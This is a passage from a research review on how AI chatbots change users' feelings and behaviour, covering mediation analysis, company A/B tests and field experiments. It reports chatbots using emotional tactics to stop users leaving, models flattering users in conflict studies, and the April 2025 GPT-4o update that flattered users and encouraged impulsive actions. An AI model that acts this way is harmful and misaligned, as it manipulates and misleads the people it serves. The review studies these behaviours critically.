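All five tactics kept people longer than the control, but the table doesn't show that emotion was the reason. The tactics also leave the user something to answer, whereas the control reply closes the conversation. An ordinary question, such as what the user is doing this evening, might also have kept people for another minute, but the experiment didn't test one.

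The reply that added the most time is also the least emotional. It offers unspecified information that the user can get only by staying. The extra time could count toward either emotional engagement or the information pathway, because curiosity is a feeling but its object here is a missing fact. The reply in which the chatbot pleads that it needs the user is much more clearly emotional, and it added the least time.

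### Does curiosity explain the extra time?

De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out which feelings kept people talking. After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and amused or pleased they had felt right after the chatbot replied to their farewell. In this analysis, the "one more thing" reply had an indirect effect through curiosity on time spent chatting, messages sent and words written. Anger was associated with more messages and words under all five tactics, but not with more time. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases.

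A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the "one more thing" reply against the control. The reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left average enjoyment about the same. This is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis because it compares randomly assigned groups. It makes enjoyment an unlikely explanation for why people stayed, unless the reply pleased some people and annoyed others.

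The estimated contribution of curiosity is small, however. In the second experiment, the indirect effect through curiosity was statistically significant but amounted to only 6 to 7 seconds and about 0.3 messages. In the first, the same reply had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages compared with the control. If the total effect was about as large the second time, curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of it.

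Measurement error may explain some of the gap, since three survey questions are a rough measure of a feeling that lasted a few seconds. Curiosity and enjoyment were also strongly correlated, at 0.74, so a regression can't easily separate them. The indirect effect of curiosity on the number of words was significant only when the researchers left enjoyment out of the analysis.

Other errors could make the feelings look more important than they were. The study did not randomize curiosity or anger, and a talkative person may be both more curious and slower to leave. The ratings also came after the extra chatting and may partly reflect it. The extra messages may even cause anger, if a user repeats that she is leaving and the chatbot pleads with her again.

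Politeness may also explain why people kept writing, but the mediation analysis left it out. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the tactics. The user replied politely in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. Many of the extra messages may have come from ordinary social habit rather than strong feeling.

An ablation would test the role of curiosity more directly. The chatbot could say what the "one more thing" is in the same message, so the user doesn't have to stay to find out. If the extra time disappeared, withholding the information was probably what kept people talking.

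Keeping people for another minute may also drive users away later. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating out of 100 was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for the plea that the chatbot needs the user and 74 for grabbing the user's arm. The "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective tactic, averaged only 43, so people didn't seem to mind it.

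### Is flattery emotional or informational?

Flattery can make people feel good, but it also contains a claim, such as that the user did nothing wrong. The two earlier studies of flattery had conflicting results about its effect, and neither randomized it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomized flattery in two experiments.

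In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. On scales from 1 to 7, participants whose model treated their actions as justified rated themselves 1.0 point more in the right, 0.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and 0.6 points more likely to use the model again for similar questions than the other group did.

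These differences are between a model that takes the user's side and one that takes the other side. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't separate how much flattery lowered people's willingness to make amends from how much criticism raised it. It also measured only intentions, and nobody checked whether participants apologized or came back to the model.

In the other experiment, 804 participants read about someone else's conflict, imagined themselves in that person's place, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. The researchers also varied the tone, using a language model to rewrite each reply in the style of a close friend without changing its content. Whether the reply was supportive or critical changed how right participants thought they were, but the friendly tone did not. This suggests that warmth wasn't responsible for the effect, although a user may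 still enjoy being told she was right, even in a neutral tone.

The effect on how much people felt they were in the right was also about twice as large for the imaginary conflicts as for people's own, at 2.0 points. If flattery worked mainly by protecting people's self-image, it should probably have had more effect when the conflict was their own. But people know much more about their own conflicts than about a story they have just read, so a model's opinion should change their minds less about their own. The two experiments differed in too many ways to settle whether flattery works mainly by protecting self-image.

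Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This is selective emphasis, like the one-sided list of facts about magnesium, and it leaves the user with less information. The effect on willingness to apologize therefore looks at least partly informational.

Participants' wish to use the model again could be more emotional, since approval is pleasant. But they also trusted the flattering model more and rated its replies as better, and people who believe they got good advice have a sensible reason to return. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a model give the same verdict about a stranger's conflict to participants who don't imagine themselves in it, and so have no reason to feel flattered.

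### When feelings change but behavior doesn't

A model can affect users' moods without clearly affecting what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes with a chatbot collecting donations for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

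The pessimistic versions clearly made people feel worse, but donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Participants gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions, a borderline significant difference. Emotional appeals didn't raise significantly more than rational ones. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect medium-sized effects but could easily have missed small ones, and people may be more careful with real money.

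Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood, but note that they did not test this with a mediation analysis. A simple one could be misleading. Pessimism lowered participants' ratings of their own mood by about 1.9 points, and each additional point of good mood was associated with a €0.52 larger donation. Multiplying these gives a loss of about €1 through mood, yet the pessimistic versions raised slightly more money.

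A loss through mood could be real if another pathway more than offset it. But the association between mood and donations may not be causal. People who care about wildlife may both enjoy the conversation more and donate more. Participants also rated their mood after deciding how much to give, so a generous decision may have cheered them up.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied exercise in people's everyday lives. They built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach that differed in how much empathy they expressed. Each participant used all three over six weeks, switching every week. The most empathetic version recognized remarks such as "I could have done better" and gave replies modeled on those of health professionals.

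Participants reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the version without empathy, 5,217 with the standard version and 4,885 with the most empathetic one. The margin of error on each figure was about 700 steps, and the differences were not significant. Participants' intention to follow the coach's advice rose faster with the most empathetic version than with the version without empathy, but the extra increase over six weeks would be less than half a point on a five-point scale.

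Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can help even when users don't notice it, but the study is too small to support much of a conclusion either way. The analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who started. They were aged 19 to 32 and reported their own step counts. Half of the people who dropped out had last talked with the version without empathy. If they left because they disliked it, the people who stayed are those who minded it least, and the comparison would understate the benefit of empathy. With so few people, the pattern could also be due to chance. Advice from one week may also have affected how much people walked the next, whichever version they were using by then.

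### Is it really attachment?

Researchers disagree about whether the feelings in these studies amount to attachment or addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* for which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies. They accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but find that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

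In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Kirk and colleagues measure the last of these, separation distress, with a single survey question. Their measure of reliance, which includes whether people wished they could discuss problems with the model between sessions, comes close to measuring another of the four. A 6-point rise in sadness is therefore evidence of an emotional effect, but not of a full attachment bond.

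The claim that some users are addicted is stronger still. According to Dolan, problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some people do use chatbots this way, and describe three types of addiction: escapist role-play, companionship, and endlessly seeking information. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that such use affects people's daily lives and that chatbot design may be partly to blame. The two views are compatible if a few users have serious problems and most do not. The third type also shows that compulsive use need not involve affection for the chatbot.

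*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires on "AI dependence" borrow symptoms such as craving and withdrawal from addiction research, and may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found six studies of psychological and emotional dependence that used quite different frameworks, including one that applied a psychological theory of love to conversations with ChatGPT.

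An evaluator who mistakes reliance on an assistant's usefulness for emotional attachment can attribute its influence to the wrong pathway. Suppose a customer of the online store would be upset to lose the assistant because it finds the right product in seconds. She might score high on a dependence scale and follow most of its recommendations without feeling any affection for it. The store should ask her separately whether she would miss the conversations and whether she would miss the help.

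## What can a company learn from A/B tests of its own model?

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its live product. This reliably shows how much a new version changes what users do, and it can cover far more people than a survey experiment. But it is poor at showing why their behavior changes, because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways and the company records only part of what happens to each user.

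### One total effect for many changes

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes A/B tests of Meta's models that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave a new model to 10% of users and the current model to another 10%, then compared the two groups' activity over seven days. Seven of the eight versions tested after the July 2024 launch increased engagement. Version 14, for example, raised "breadth", the share of periods in which users were active, by 8.8%.

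These figures are total effects on logged behavior, and each combines the effects of many changes to the model. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Two versions also added ways of generating images. Fewer refusals could raise engagement by giving users more information, and a more positive tone could raise it by affecting how they feel. Comparing versions doesn't separate these two pathways. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, but "depth", the amount of activity among users who were active at all, rose by 18.2% with version 11 and fell by 2.9% with version 12.

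Depth is also hard to interpret because a new version can change who is active. If it attracts casual users who send one message and leave, average depth falls even if nobody else chats less.

Randomization rules out other explanations for the total effect. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that users of an upgraded chatbot were 2.39 times as likely to return after seven days, but it compares July with October, when a different phase of the sports competition was under way. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the increase to the upgrade alone. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) avoids this problem with a randomized test on nearly two million visitors to the shopping service Taobao Live. But the test compared two complete systems, so it can't show which component caused the difference.

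Testing smaller changes helps only up to a point. Nie and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the formula used for one stage of training, and one had 1.52% more breadth. But a different formula can change the tone, length and choice of facts in a model's responses all at once. Adding a line to the model's instructions is usually a narrower change, and comparing versions with and without that line is an ablation on real users.

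### Separating recommendations from search at Etsy

Yin and Hong tried to split the total effect of an A/B test at Etsy without running another experiment. Etsy had changed the part of its site that recommends products. Clicks on recommendations rose by 28%, but clicks on search results fell by 1.4%, and the share of users who bought something rose by only 0.22%, an increase that could be due to chance. Yin and Hong suspected that better recommendations led to more purchases but also drew people away from searches that would have led to a purchase.

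The mediator here is the number of search clicks. The change being tested could also have altered behavior on any of Etsy's hundreds of other pages. Some of those shifts in behavior might affect how much people search, and others might result from it. Nobody measured them all, so the usual assumption of sequential ignorability was hard to defend.

Yin and Hong therefore define a generalized indirect effect, which includes every route that passes through search clicks at some point, even if it also passes through other pages. The generalized direct effect includes all other routes. They estimate both from two regressions, where the version is 0 for the old module and 1 for the new one:

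Search clicks = a₀ + a₁ × version

Purchases = b₀ + b₁ × version + b₂ × search clicks + b₃ × version × search clicks

Indirect effect = a₁ × (b₂ + b₃)

Direct effect = b₁ + b₃ × a₀

The direct effect was a 0.50% increase in the share of users who bought something, and the indirect effect was a 0.28% decrease. Etsy kept the new module and decided to improve its search next. The evidence for the direct effect was fairly weak, because the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.47% either way.

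### Would this work for a chatbot?

The method assumes that all relationships are linear and that each mediator is as good as randomly assigned once the version and the earlier mediators are known. Yin and Hong present a proof that, under these assumptions, the two regressions give the right answer even if nobody measured the other mediators.

That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose 40% of the online store's users warm to the assistant in the old version and 60% do in the new version. Regardless of how long they chat, 20% of users who warm to it buy magnesium, compared with 10% of the others. Three quarters of those who warm to it have a long chat, compared with one quarter of the others. The new version raises purchases from 14% to 16%, and chat length causes none of this increase. The regressions still attribute about half a percentage point to chat length, because users who have long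 chats are more likely to have warmed to the assistant. The example meets the stated assumptions, so the method also appears to need the assumption that no unmeasured earlier mediator affects both the chosen mediator and the outcome.

Unmeasured differences between users, like keenness in the store's experiment, cause a similar problem. At Etsy, people in the mood to buy probably search more, which would make the indirect effect look too negative and the direct effect too positive. Etsy had little background data to adjust for this because many customers check out as guests.

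The method's other assumptions would also be harder to meet with a chatbot. Yin and Hong exclude causal loops, but someone who likes an assistant may ask it more questions and then like it more because of the answers. They also assume that mediators don't interact, which rules out the possibility that warmth makes facts more persuasive. A website records search clicks exactly, but a chatbot company would have to estimate claims from transcripts and would usually have no direct record of worry or affection.

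### More bookings, more cancellations

Mediation analysis can also help when a bad outcome might be a side effect of more activity. *Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (Öztan, van Havre and colleagues, 2018) discusses a text box meant to reduce cancellations by explaining a property's policies. If the text box leads people to make more bookings, total cancellations can rise even though each booking is no more likely to be cancelled. The number of bookings is therefore a mediator between the text box and total cancellations.

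They illustrated this with simulated data on 100,000 visitors, 40% of them business travelers. The text box led business travelers to make three bookings instead of one and had no effect on anyone else. With or without the text box, business travelers canceled 14% of their bookings and other visitors canceled 7%, so the true direct effect was zero.

| Analysis | Estimated extra cancellations per day |
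|---|---|
| Total effect | 384 |
| Direct effect, adjusting only for bookings | 65 |
| Direct effect among business travelers | 6 (could be zero) |
| Direct effect among other travelers | 1 (could be zero) |

Adjusting only for bookings gave a false direct effect because travelers who make many bookings are more often business travelers, who cancel more. Adjusting for traveler type as well removed the false effect, but Öztan and colleagues knew there was no other confounder only because they had created the data.

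The online store could face the same problem with returned bottles. If the new assistant sells more magnesium, returns will probably rise too. A higher return rate per bottle might mean that the assistant is pressuring people into purchases they regret, or that it is attracting more first-time buyers, who might return more bottles whatever it told them.

### Using many past tests as instruments

A company with many past A/B tests can compare their effects on claims and purchases. If the tests that added more claims also added proportionally more purchases, the ratio of added purchases to added claims estimates the effect of a claim. The tests then serve as instruments, as in the encouragement designs described earlier.

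This fails if the tests also affected purchases in other ways that correlated with the number of claims. In the following invented example, each extra claim adds 0.5 points to purchases, but the changes that added claims also made the assistant warmer.

| Past test | Extra claims | Increase in purchases from claims | Total increase, including warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 2 | 1 point | 1.5 points |
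| More citations | 4 | 2 points | 3 points |
| New model | 6 | 3 points | 4.5 points |

The company observes only the last column, so it would estimate 0.75 points per claim. More tests of the same kind would not correct this estimate. If warmth rose in some tests and fell in others, regardless of the number of claims, its effects would tend to cancel out.

In *Causal Meta-Mediation Analysis*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2020) try to remove such direct effects by predicting each test's direct effect from its known characteristics and subtracting it from the total effect. The method allows for unmeasured confounders, but it assumes that the mediator affects the outcome in the same way in every test. Like the parallel design, it also assumes that the treatment and the mediator don't interact.

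Chance is another problem, because most product changes shift a mediator only slightly. If one group happens to include more keen users, it will hear more claims and buy more magnesium even if the new version changed nothing. Across many tests, these chance differences can look like an effect of claims on purchases. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies can detect this by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. Strong relationships between measures can still appear in the reshuffled tests, even though those tests contain no real effects.

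One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and estimate the change in claims from one half and the change in purchases from the other. A chance surplus of keen users in one half then affects only one estimate.

### How long does a test need to run?

Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts said tests typically last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most tests lasted two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. The workshop dealt mainly with recommendation and search systems, but Sigerson and colleagues note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

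Short tests often lead to the same decision as longer ones. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. This is less reassuring for safety than for product decisions, because the decision would have changed in about ten tests. Decisions also easily match when a change has no clear effect at either time, and two months may be too short to observe attachment or a gradual loss of trust.

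The size of an effect can change over time even when early and later results support the same decision. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

The experts agreed that effects rarely change direction, but identified three situations in which this is more likely: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and some pricing tests. For a random group of users, for example, Facebook stopped using several signals of content quality, including one that identified clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

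Flattery may resemble clickbait, since people can enjoy it at first and later trust the assistant less. These examples are a good reason to test changes in flattery for longer than changes to a button, although they don't show that flattery resembles clickbait in this way.

Longer tests are harder to interpret if the product keeps changing. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) followed 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app for 11 months. An automated system chose marketing messages for 90% of them, while the rest got the usual messages. The system raised the number of days with any activity by 2.8% during the first four months, when marketers were supplying new material, and by 2.4% during the next seven. The gains were declining toward the end. Because the system kept learning, these figures describe a series of versions rather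 than a single one. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler work for the company that sells the system.

### Why a surrogate must carry the whole effect

When companies can't wait for a long-term outcome, they use a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts it. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same outcome, and the workshop's experts considered it hard to improve on. Other surrogates combine several measures, such as clicks and return visits.

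Suppose the online store wants to know how many people will still use its assistant in six months. In past records, users who returned the next day were 30 percentage points more likely to still be using it six months later. The new version raises next-day return by 4 points, so the store predicts that six-month use will rise by 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 points.

This prediction assumes that next-day return is a mediator and that the new version has no direct effect on long-term use. If the new version also flatters people, and the flattery gradually lowers their long-term use by 2 points whether or not they return the next day, the net result is a loss of 0.8 points. The prediction then has the wrong sign, even though the store measured next-day return correctly. A surrogate such as next-day return is therefore valid only if the whole effect passes through it, which is a strong assumption.

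The 30-point difference must also be causal. People with more free time may be more likely both to return the next day and to keep using the assistant. If so, getting others to return won't have the same benefit. The relationship must still hold for the new version. A company could raise seven-day return by sending everyone a reminder on the seventh day, but this might do nothing for long-term use.

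Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the assumption of full mediation almost by definition, because it keeps affecting users after the test ends. A surrogate can still be useful for ranking product changes, but a company needs some long experiments to check the surrogate. These experiments may be unrepresentative, because companies tend to end tests with very large effects early.

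### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test can show good results on the measures it records and still miss a serious problem, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that the company finished releasing on April 25 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

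Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. These A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Offline tests also generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

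*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to employees, users of the winning version, called HH internally, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and to validate users.

People may well have preferred HH, as the A/B test indicated, but approval and daily return rates don't distinguish a model that helps people from one that flatters them. People also preferred the flattering model in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

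OpenAI thinks several changes may have caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. If so, testing each change separately could not have revealed the full effect, just as separate ablations can miss an interaction.

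The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that earlier version was also somewhat sycophantic. If the A/B test used it as the baseline, the test measured only how much users liked the additional flattery.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy, letting behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, giving testers' judgments more weight, and sometimes inviting volunteers to try a model before launch.

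### Testing prompts on a mental health chatbot

A later series of A/B tests included a safeguard against this kind of failure. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of tests on Ash, a mental health chatbot. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed changes to the chatbot's instructions. Clinical experts reviewed the proposals, and the company tested up to three of them for about 48 hours. The company ruled out any version that reduced safety or increased sycophancy. It then adopted the remaining version that most increased next-day return, if any did.

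In the fourth round, instructions to be brief had an acceptable effect on next-day return, but the rule excluded them because 13.8% of the resulting replies were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the existing instructions. In the fifth round, a change called "Honest over agreeable" raised next-day return by 5.1%, one of only two individually clear gains. Less agreeable behavior can therefore also bring users back the next day, although the new instructions may have changed more than honesty.

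Multiplying the gains from all the rounds gives a 29.4% increase in next-day return. This is too high because the company chose the largest of several uncertain estimates in each round, and the largest is often inflated by chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2%, with a range of 4.4% to 22.7%.

Next-day return was a surrogate for what the company ultimately wanted, such as fewer symptoms of depression, which takes longer and costs more to measure. Zhu and colleagues justify this surrogate partly with a study in which Ash users who engaged more also improved more. But people who are recovering may find it easier to keep using an app. Even if using Ash helps, a change that brings people back by making them dependent on it might not reduce their symptoms.

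### When one user's version affects another

A/B tests normally assume that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. This assumption can fail if users talk to each other, or if a system learns from one group and applies what it learned to both. For example, if the company also retrains the old assistant on ratings from users of the new one, the two versions become more alike and the test underestimates the difference between them.

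A system that learns from its users can also add a pathway that the company didn't plan. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform's campaign of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. The platform promoted these videos to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and their overall engagement remained higher for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommendation system learned from users' responses that many of them liked celebrity videos, and then showed them more. On this account, the effect came partly from the system's reaction to users, not the message itself. An assistant that remembers past conversations could react in a similar way.

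A user's earlier conversations can also affect later ones, as in a crossover design. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of AI programming assistants that randomized each new conversation, so the same person could meet several versions. This gives more data per person, but a frustrating session with one version may lower the rating of the next. To study attachment, the online store should therefore assign each user to one version for the whole test.

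### Do users need to consent?

People in an A/B test often don't know they are in one. This seems acceptable when a company compares two reasonable ways of answering a question, but it is harder to defend when the company makes an assistant warmer to see whether lonely customers buy more.

One argument for testing without specific consent is that the company could instead release the new version to everyone, which would expose more people and reveal less about its effects. But this argument justifies only tests of changes the company would have made anyway, not making an assistant more manipulative to measure the result.

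Zhu and colleagues report that users of Ash opted in to providing their data, and that an independent ethics board classified the study as exempt under category 4(ii). Under US research rules, this category covers the secondary use of records when researchers can't readily identify the people in them. Agreeing to share a conversation is different from agreeing to talk to a model with experimental instructions during a mental health problem. The company had other protections, including the clinical review and an automatic return to the previous instructions if safety deteriorated.

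Protecting users can also limit what a company learns. Ash's developers would not keep people on instructions they strongly believed to be worse, so no group stayed on the original version throughout. The developers had to combine eight short comparisons instead of measuring the long-term effect directly.

Inviting volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do, makes consent easier to get but changes who takes part. The company can still compare versions fairly by assigning them at random among the volunteers, but the result may not apply to people who would never volunteer. Telling participants that the test concerns flattery could also make them notice it more, so a company could ask for consent to tests of tone in general, let people leave at any time, and explain afterward which version they had.

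## What can outside researchers learn from field experiments?

Outside researchers can't assign ChatGPT's users to different versions of the model, but they can randomize whether people use it at all. They do this in field experiments, which are randomized experiments on people in their ordinary lives. Researchers can use three designs without the developer's help.

| Design | Whose behavior it describes | What it compares |
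|---|---|---|
| Pay people to stop using AI | Current users who will stop for the sum offered | Doing without AI and carrying on as usual |
| Give or encourage access | People who take up the offer | Having the tool and not having it yet |
| Invite people to a conversation and observe them afterward | People who accept the invitation | Having the conversation and only agreeing to it |

A/B tests usually compare two versions of a model, whereas these designs compare having a model with not having one. The results therefore depend on what people do without one, such as asking a friend.

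### Paying people to stop

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 of them, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants who complied got $80 for the two weeks or $5.71 for the one day.

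Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). Mood, general well-being and working time did not differ detectably.

Dropout could explain some of this. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had left, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group had more money at stake. So about 14% of the people who finished in the two-week group would probably have quit if they had been in the one-day group. To explain the whole difference in loneliness, these people would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else for reasons unrelated to AI. That seems unlikely, but a smaller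 bias is possible. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropout.

Among people who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. The main analysis compares everyone by assigned group, so it probably understates the effect of stopping completely. A more serious concern is that participants knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness and contacts, so people who expected a break from AI to make them more sociable may have reported that it did.

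Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Its members said they were using AI less, but usage data from those who agreed to share it showed no clear difference between the groups. If the effect on loneliness is real, it may have lasted because people had changed their social habits.

A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. Zhao and colleagues state that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

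### Substitution

Of these people, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had been replacing other people as a source of practical help.

A model can also change behavior through substitution, when people ask it instead of another person. This pathway is separate from the three this report has covered so far. Suppose a customer of the online store used to ask her sister about supplements like magnesium but now asks the assistant. She talks to her sister less, regardless of what the assistant tells her or how it makes her feel. An ablation can't detect this, because the ablated assistant replaces the sister too. An A/B test would also miss it unless people used one version more than the other.

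The experiment provides suggestive evidence of substitution. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which is a different explanation, and 42% reported little or no change. People may not notice small changes in whom they ask, so 7.7% could be too low.

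Zhao and colleagues also ran an exploratory mediation analysis. The indirect effect on later loneliness was −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socializing after one week and −0.054 through satisfaction with social contact. Both uncertainty ranges excluded zero, the first only barely. The two effects come from separate models and may overlap, so they can't be added. Confounding is also plausible, since someone who happened to make a friend that week would both socialize more and feel less lonely.

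Even without confounding, this analysis would not establish substitution, meaning that people who lost AI asked other people instead. It examines a later step, the link from social contact to loneliness. People could have socialized more simply because they had more time.

One result is weak evidence against substitution. If each question to ChatGPT replaced a question to a person, heavy users should have benefited most from stopping, but the effect on loneliness did not vary with daily use. Daily use was self-reported in minutes, however, which is a rough measure. The effect was larger for people with older accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, but long-standing users may also differ in other ways.

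A better test would add a third group that gives up AI but can send questions to a team of librarians. If contact with friends and family rose only among people who gave up AI without access to the librarians, the need for help would be the likely reason. If it rose equally in both groups that gave up AI, free time would be a more plausible reason. Researchers could also ask participants each day what they did the last time they would have used AI.

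*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for companion chatbots. Sustained use predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study did not randomize use, so loneliness may have led people to the chatbots.

### Giving people a mental health app

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested the opposite change, giving access to people who had none. They used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild psychological distress. A random half got free access to an app called Mindsurf, and the other half got access six months later. Mindsurf combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. It uses cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

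Over the six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. In the group with access, 50% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Of the women offered the app, 87% downloaded it. If the offer helped only the women who downloaded the app, the effect on them was 0.29 ÷ 0.87 = 0.33 standard deviations. This is the same calculation as in an encouragement design.

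These results also rest on self-reports, but the researchers checked for some of the usual problems. Survey completion did not differ detectably between the groups. The researchers also told a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis. This did not make the effects larger, as it might have if women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Use of the app fell from 82% of the treatment group in the first week to 10% in week 26, but the benefit at six months was still about 0.25 standard deviations. After three months, Angelucci and colleagues had randomly extended access for half of the treatment group. The extension increased use by 68 minutes on average but produced no detectable further improvement. Time spent in an app can therefore be a poor surrogate for its benefits. The extension came when most women had already stopped using the app, so the result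 doesn't rule out a benefit from heavier use in the first month.

The trial is much less informative about how the app worked. A mediation analysis attributed 34% to 48% of the effect to better sleep and healthier behavior such as exercise, and at most 5% to psychotherapy. Angelucci and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were not designed to show whether new habits caused the improvement. Causation could run the other way, since people sleep better when they are less anxious. The paper also describes a sleep index that includes a question from the depression questionnaire, which is part of the mental health index. A better answer to that question would improve both the mediator and the outcome, inflating the share attributed to sleep.

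The trial also can't show how much the AI contributed, because the control group had no app. A version with the exercises and diary but no chatbot would have been a useful comparison. The researchers couldn't see the conversations for privacy reasons, so they couldn't count the claims or techniques in them.

Women with access to the app were 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, so the app did not replace human therapists. Milder symptoms possibly made it easier to seek help. Fewer than a third of the participants had seen a therapist in the year before the trial, so most had no sessions for the app to replace. Whether an app replaces human help may therefore depend on how much of it people already have.

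### Inviting people who posted toxic comments

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. Between August 2023 and April 2024, a bot invited 7,393 people to talk with a chatbot about their behavior online. Each of them had posted a comment that was removed and that software also rated as toxic. The 893 people (12%) who agreed were not paid.

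The researchers randomized people only after they had agreed to discuss their behavior, assigning 553 to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that heard nothing more. This timing matters because people who agree may already want to improve their behavior. People also tend to behave better after an unusually bad moment without any intervention, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the chatbots' effect.

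The chatbots took five approaches, including telling stories, citing community norms, and asking people about a time they had behaved in a way they weren't proud of. In the four weeks after a person's comment was removed, no approach significantly changed how toxic their comments were, how much they posted, or how often moderators removed their comments.

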